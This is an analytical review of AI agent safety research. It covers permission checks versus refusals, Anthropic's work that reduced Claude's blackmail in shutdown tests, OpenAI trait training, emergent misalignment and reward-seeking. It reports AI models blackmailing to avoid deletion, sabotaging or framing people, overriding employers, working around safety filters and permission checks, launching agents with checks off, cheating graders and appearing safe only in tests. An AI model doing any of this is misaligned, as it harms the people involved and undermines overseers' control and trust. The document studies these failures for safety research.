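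Another of their findings supports permissions more directly. In ordinary work with no attacker, leading models used only the minimum authority they needed in fewer than 15% of requests. One reason is that broad tools often require fewer details than narrow ones. For example, an agent might have to name a folder to use a narrow tool, but not to use one that covers the whole account. Refusal training is unlikely to fix this because nobody has asked for anything wrong, but a permission check could block the broader tool.

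A model can sometimes know the user's authority, because a developer can often state in the system prompt who the user is and what they may do. *Mind the GAP* tested cautious prompts that told models to verify authorisation and not to open sensitive personal data without explicit permission. With these prompts, all six models made fewer forbidden tool calls. They still broke the rules too often for a prompt alone to be reliable, but they could evidently use information about authority when they had it.

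### Why permissions cannot judge intent

A permission check can confirm that a user is allowed to send email, but it can't detect that the email is part of a fraud. Such a check would probably have let GPT-5.5 help the founder hide his $35,000, because he was using his own company's records on his own laptop.

Li and Zhao define a safe action as one that accomplishes what the user intends, stays within the agent's permissions, and doesn't obey a malicious request or an injected instruction. Least privilege secures the second condition. It can also limit the damage from an injected instruction, but it doesn't determine whether a user's own request is malicious, so something else has to judge that. Li and Zhao accept refusal as a proper tool against harmful content, and they list which protections should remain in the model as an open problem.

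Many malicious requests to agents are still requests for harmful content. In 47 of the 100 tasks in the first browser study, the agent had to write something harmful and spread it, such as by email or social media post. A user can do that from an account they are entitled to use.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that malicious users give an agent 100 tasks, of which 60 stay within the users' own permissions and 40 exceed them. Perfect permission checks would stop the 40 but let through all 60. A model that refuses 88% of malicious tasks, roughly the rate for Opus 4.6, would let through 12 of the 100. With both protections, only about seven would get through (12% of 60). Permission checks therefore add something to refusals but are a poor substitute for them, at least against misuse. Refusals rarely prevent an agent's own mistakes, so permission checks may well be the more useful protection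 there.

Real permission checks are also imperfect. Cartagena and Teixeira tested software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' results. With a neutral prompt, the software cut the share of runs in which private data appeared in the model's message by between 6 and 31 percentage points, depending on the model. But the models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without it. The software also checked each call separately, so it could miss harm caused by a combination of permitted calls.

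A model may even behave worse because it relies on permissions to prevent harm. In one of the runs, Claude identified a request as a manipulation attempt and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It then tried to read four sets of production credentials, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. The controls existed and blocked the attempt, but without them Claude would have obtained the credentials.

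Agents can sometimes get around the checks, too. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. Still, permissions work best when the agent doesn't look for ways around them, and it has to learn that in training.

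## How training in conversation changes an agent's conduct

Refusals learned in chat hold up unevenly once a model has tools, but a model can learn other things from conversation besides when to refuse. People who defend harm prevention in chat as a way to build good habits may mean that the model keeps the dispositions it learned in chat when it works as an agent. Or they may mean that developers gain skills and procedures from dealing with simpler harms, then use them on harder ones.

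The claim about the model has the better evidence. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic stopped Claude from blackmailing people in tests, partly by training it on conversations in which it gave advice. Researchers at OpenAI have since reported a similar effect.

### What developers learn from simpler harms

Support for the claim about developers comes mostly from their own accounts. According to Kutasov and colleagues, blackmail was one of the first alignment problems that Anthropic tried to solve in its models, and the work led to a process that is now standard. Staff propose a cause, test it experimentally, look for a remedy that also works on a test unlike the training, and then apply it to a full-scale model while watching for side effects. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* makes the related argument that work on preventing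 misuse would also help control an AI system attempting a takeover.

This is plausible, but experience with chat can also mislead a company. Anthropic's chat training had been good enough for chat models, and the company was still relying on it when its models began to work as agents. Blackmail was also an agent's failure, so solving it is better evidence for the value of practice in general than for the value of practice on chat harms. Companies also may not use the safeguards they have built. OpenAI switched off its product filters for the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face.

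Nobody can easily test whether a company would have handled agents worse if it had never worried about chat. That possibility is a reasonable additional reason for chat safeguards, but too weak to justify them alone.

### Why Claude blackmailed a fictional employee

In one version of the blackmail test, the model is an agent that reads and answers an organisation's email. It learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can accept the decision, object openly or threaten to expose the affair. In two related tests, the model has a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

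Kutasov and colleagues considered three reasons why Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, or the models might have picked it up while learning other skills. They think the third reason, a gap in the safety training, is largely responsible. Nearly all of that training was chat without tools, so the models were unfamiliar with situations in which an agent faces its own deletion. The models may have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction.

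Results from a sabotage test support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behavior depended partly on the character it had learned to play. This could matter in practice because companies often rename the agents they build on Claude.

Before a model had any chat training, the researchers also changed its predictions about how AIs behave. They trained it on fictional stories they had written about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and character it wants Claude to have. This reduced misconduct, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

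However, a remedy can work without showing what caused the misconduct. The researchers argue against the other two explanations because misconduct fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had not read the extra documents. But the training tasks in that experiment all aimed to make the model harmless, so the result is good evidence that safety training wasn't rewarding blackmail, and much weaker evidence about whether training in coding and other skills was.

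### Examples with reasons

Anthropic's researchers first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of situations like those in the tests, each offering an AI agent an unethical way to reach its goal. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the agent refused to act unethically. This reduced the model's average rate of misconduct across the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

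Next they changed how the agent explained itself. They tried different instructions in the system prompt while generating the responses, and the most effective one told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training so the model would learn to respond that way without it. The agent still resisted the temptation in every example, but it now tended to discuss its ethical obligations instead of ignoring the opportunity. Training on these responses cut misconduct to about 3%.

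The table gives the main results. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Added training | Amount | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Agents resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasons and more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
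| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The reasons here are the explanations a user would see, because the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning. These explanations might help by narrowing down what the model learns. An agent that leaves Kyle's secret alone could be following many rules, such as avoiding gossip, never mentioning affairs or doing as little as possible. If it also explains that it shouldn't coerce people to protect itself, it is following a rule that applies to situations with no affair and no email. This account fits the results, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

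### Advice that changed what an agent did

The advice conversations were much less like the tests than the other training examples were. In these conversations, a user has a reasonable goal but could reach it by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks Claude what to do. Claude answers thoughtfully, in line with its constitution. In the tests, the model faces the dilemma itself and acts through tools.

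Even so, 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. The paper's introduction gives the resulting misconduct rate as zero, while its detailed results imply about 1%. Either figure is strong evidence that training on conversations can change what an agent does, even when the conversations contain no tool calls and the model plays a different role in them.

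Most of the improvement came from the content of the replies. To produce the advice, Claude drafted a user's request, improved it and wrote a reply, then rewrote the reply using the relevant part of the constitution. Without that final rewrite, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests, only slightly less than the original 22%. When the researchers skipped improving the requests, the rate rose only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

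A developer can't assume that any sort of chat training will make agents behave better, since Claude 4 had already had a great deal of it. The successful conversations taught judgement about difficult cases more than refusal, and a company could have trained on them without blocking any harmful requests in its chat product. Their success supports training good conduct in chat, but it isn't evidence that refusing more requests would make agents safer.

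Conversation is not always the best way to teach a model. When the researchers turned documents about the constitution into questions and answers, models trained on these learned the facts less well than models trained on the original documents. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents and learns from chat how to use it.

They also tested a smaller change to ordinary safety training, in which a user makes a harmful request and reinforcement learning rewards a good response. They kept the user's words the same but added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and the model was still talking to a person, but performance on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests improved faster. They call the effect substantial in the introduction and small but significant in the results section. Because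 the tools and the prompts changed together, it is unclear from this experiment how much each contributed.

This change takes little effort and might also make refusals learned in chat more likely to hold once a model has tools. A model that has only refused when it had no tools might learn to associate having tools with acting, and the mixed training would weaken that association. Kutasov and colleagues did not measure this effect.

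### Why a better score can leave conduct unchanged

Training on examples that resembled the tests eventually brought misconduct in those tests down to about 1%, similar to the result from the advice, but it led to worse conduct elsewhere than the advice did. This difference matters because a developer wants a low test score only as a sign of good conduct in other situations.

The researchers compared the models on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of misconduct. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice scored best overall, ahead of the one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like examples. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on test-like examples. That model almost never blackmailed anybody in the tests, but it misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5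 and the Claude 4.6 models.

Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 22% of the situations that could prompt misconduct, and that a test covers 1% of those situations. If training on near-copies of the test lowers misconduct from 22% to 1% in the tested situations and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls only to 21.8%. The model is hardly safer, and the developer can no longer use the test to detect the problem.

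Advice conversations share few surface details with the tests, so a model trained on them can't do well on the tests just by learning to recognise an email system, a pending shutdown and a secret it could exploit. An improvement is therefore more likely to reflect a general change in the model's behaviour. The models in these experiments also finished pre-training before Anthropic published the original blackmail study, so their pre-training data did not include accounts of the test, though the data for newer models may well include them.

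These results cover three kinds of fictional scenario, small and medium-sized models, and one company's training methods. Anthropic has used the new techniques on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in the company's tests. Yet in the summer 2026 case studies, several of these later models overrode their fictional employers or mislabelled data to protect values they shared. Teaching a model to reason about ethics may also make it more likely to act on its own conclusions, though no experiment has isolated that effect.

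### A similar result at OpenAI

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested the same general idea with a different method. They wrote realistic conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or caution about serious risks. In one, a manager wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for an important visitor. A good answer steers the manager towards a small, reversible change.

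These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model received only ordinary training, with the same amount of computing. The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It improved significantly, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and declined significantly on three. It also did better on a test of deception in tool use, although the researchers had not explicitly trained it to behave well when using tools.

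In a stricter version of the experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding problems, for example, rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

Practice in talking about difficult situations was evidently not enough without rewards for the chosen traits. Rewarding those traits improved results on seven of ten representative tests, but when the researchers kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten.

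Outside researchers have partly replicated this. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on one company's methods, but developers can't count on it for every model.

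### Whether good habits survive further training

Developers keep training a model after teaching it to behave well, often to make it more useful, and this further training can undo the earlier work. Plaut tested whether this happens, using 144 simulated tasks in which an agent could cause harm while carrying out a legitimate request. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient but doesn't give the amount. One model guessed a dose and overwrote the existing order. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the amount.

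Plaut trained four small open-weight models first on safety and then on helpfulness, and compared them with models trained on only one of the two. Persistence is the share of the safety gain that remained:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

Plaut found that, on average, 84% of the gain from safety training persisted after later helpfulness training, with individual models ranging from 64% to slightly over 100%. To illustrate with invented scores, if safety training alone produced 2.5, helpfulness training alone 1.5, and safety training followed by helpfulness training 2.34, persistence would be (2.34 − 1.5)/(2.5 − 1.5), or 84%. Helpfulness was much less durable, with only about 4% to 11% of the gain surviving later safety training.

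The safety gains lasted, but models that became safer also became less helpful, almost in proportion. Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much.

This is encouraging about safety training in general, but Plaut's safety training used agent tasks, so it is not evidence that habits from chat carry over to them. Learning to refuse requests for weapons does not necessarily teach a model to check a patient's dose. All four models had already had safety training from their developers, but at the start they scored only about 1.4 to 1.7 out of 3 for safety and tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

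Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found a less reassuring result in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They took models with ordinary safety training, trained them further on harmless examples of agents browsing the web or writing code, and then gave them harmful tasks.

| Model | Type of task | Harmful tasks completed, before and after | Harmful tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
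| Llama 3.1 8B | Web | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B | Web | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Web | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B | Code | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Code | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Code | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

After training, the models completed more harmful tasks in all eight comparisons and refused fewer in six. The rise came partly from greater skill. Llama's completion rate on harmful web tasks rose by 38 percentage points, 24 from fewer refusals and 14 from fewer failed attempts. GLM and Qwen completed far more of these tasks even though they also refused slightly more. Greater skill is still dangerous if a model doesn't also become better at refusing.

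Agent training may have suppressed the habit of refusing more than erased it. Llama's refusals nearly always began with words such as "I cannot", but after agent training the model was much more likely to start straight on the task. When Hahm and colleagues made it start every answer with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then used an automated search to find opening words that greatly increased refusals with little loss of performance on harmless tasks. So the models could apparently still tell many harmful tasks from harmless ones.

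The two studies are compatible. Plaut's models learned caution on agent tasks and kept most of it through more training on the same kind of task. The models in the other study learned refusal mainly from their developers' safety training, and they lost much of it when they learned a new way of working. This suggests that safety training lasts better when it covers the setting where the model will later work. But the studies also used different training methods and measured different harms, so neither tests that explanation directly.

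Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of their documents and chat examples lasted through reinforcement learning. This was a mild test, since the reinforcement learning also aimed at harmlessness. Claude Opus 4.5 and later models are more persuasive evidence because they did well after full commercial training, though Anthropic improved several other parts of its training at the same time.

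### How bad habits spread

Training can spread bad dispositions as well as good ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code and not warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, up from none. Some of these answers said that AIs should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

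The apparent motive also seems to matter. When users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code for purposes such as teaching, the model wrote the same code but did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learned from the intention its answers seemed to show. This fits Anthropic's finding that a model learned more from the same good action when it came with a reason.

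Counting refusals could miss the problem, because models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. The misalignment was also stronger when a question asked for an answer formatted as code, like the training data. A bad habit learned in one kind of work might therefore stay mostly hidden in ordinary chat. These experiments measured answers to questions, so they show that habits spread between subjects but don't establish how such a model would act with tools.

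Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer a reason the effect is so broad. A model could learn to misbehave on only one subject, but general misalignment fits the training examples better and is more stable when the researchers disturb the model slightly. They got a model to misbehave on only one subject by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour.

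Training a model to behave well may partly protect it from the effects of later harmful training. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice, then tested them on other subjects. A general alignment score fell by 0.36 in a model that had not been through reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 in one that had been rewarded for good conduct. The comparison doesn't show whether those rewards made the difference, since reinforcement learning of any kind might have had a similar effect.

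### Models that learn to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each answer. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developer intends, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which is called reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both strategies produce the same behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy read invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy read documents stating the reverse. The researchers used documents because a model that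 reads such a claim in a prompt may suspect a test.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. Among copies taken from an early stage of training, the one that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other broke it 24% of the time. Among copies from a late stage, the rates were 87% and 9%. The model's behavior had come to depend heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Because these versions had no safety training, the results don't show how the released o3 behaves.

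Højmark and colleagues point out that reward-seeking may depend on the setting. A model might try to satisfy people in chat but think about graders in agent tasks that resemble its training. Its good behaviour in conversation would then be a poor guide to its conduct as an agent.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The study was a small course project on a different model, so it limits how far the o3 result generalises but doesn't cast much doubt on the result itself.

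*Physics of RL*, a post that works through a simple mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such hypotheses.

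As a simplified example, suppose training has 20 rounds, and each round doubles the strength of every strategy that earns reward in it. Guessing what the grader wants starts out a thousand times weaker than a habit suited to one kind of task. If every round uses the same kind of task, both strategies double 20 times, and guessing stays a thousand times weaker. If the rounds cover ten kinds of task, two rounds each, every specialised habit doubles only twice. Guessing still doubles 20 times, because it earns reward in every round, and ends up about 260 times stronger than any of them. In the model from *Physics of RL*, enough variety likewise makes reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare.

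The same arithmetic would favour honesty if every kind of task rewarded it, which may partly explain why varied safety training worked well at Anthropic. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the strength of a model's dispositions before reinforcement learning affects what that training strengthens. If real training works this way, good habits from early conversations and documents could have a large effect later, provided that the later tasks don't reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that encourage it.

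Safety training usually has a grader too, so a model might learn only what safety graders like to see. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models can learn to appear safe only in situations that look like tests, sometimes with no drop in their normal scores. An honest agent and one that was pleasing its grader would give the same answers in graded conversations, so running more of them would not show a developer which kind they had trained. Changing what the agent believes about the grader, as in the o3 experiment, could reveal the difference.
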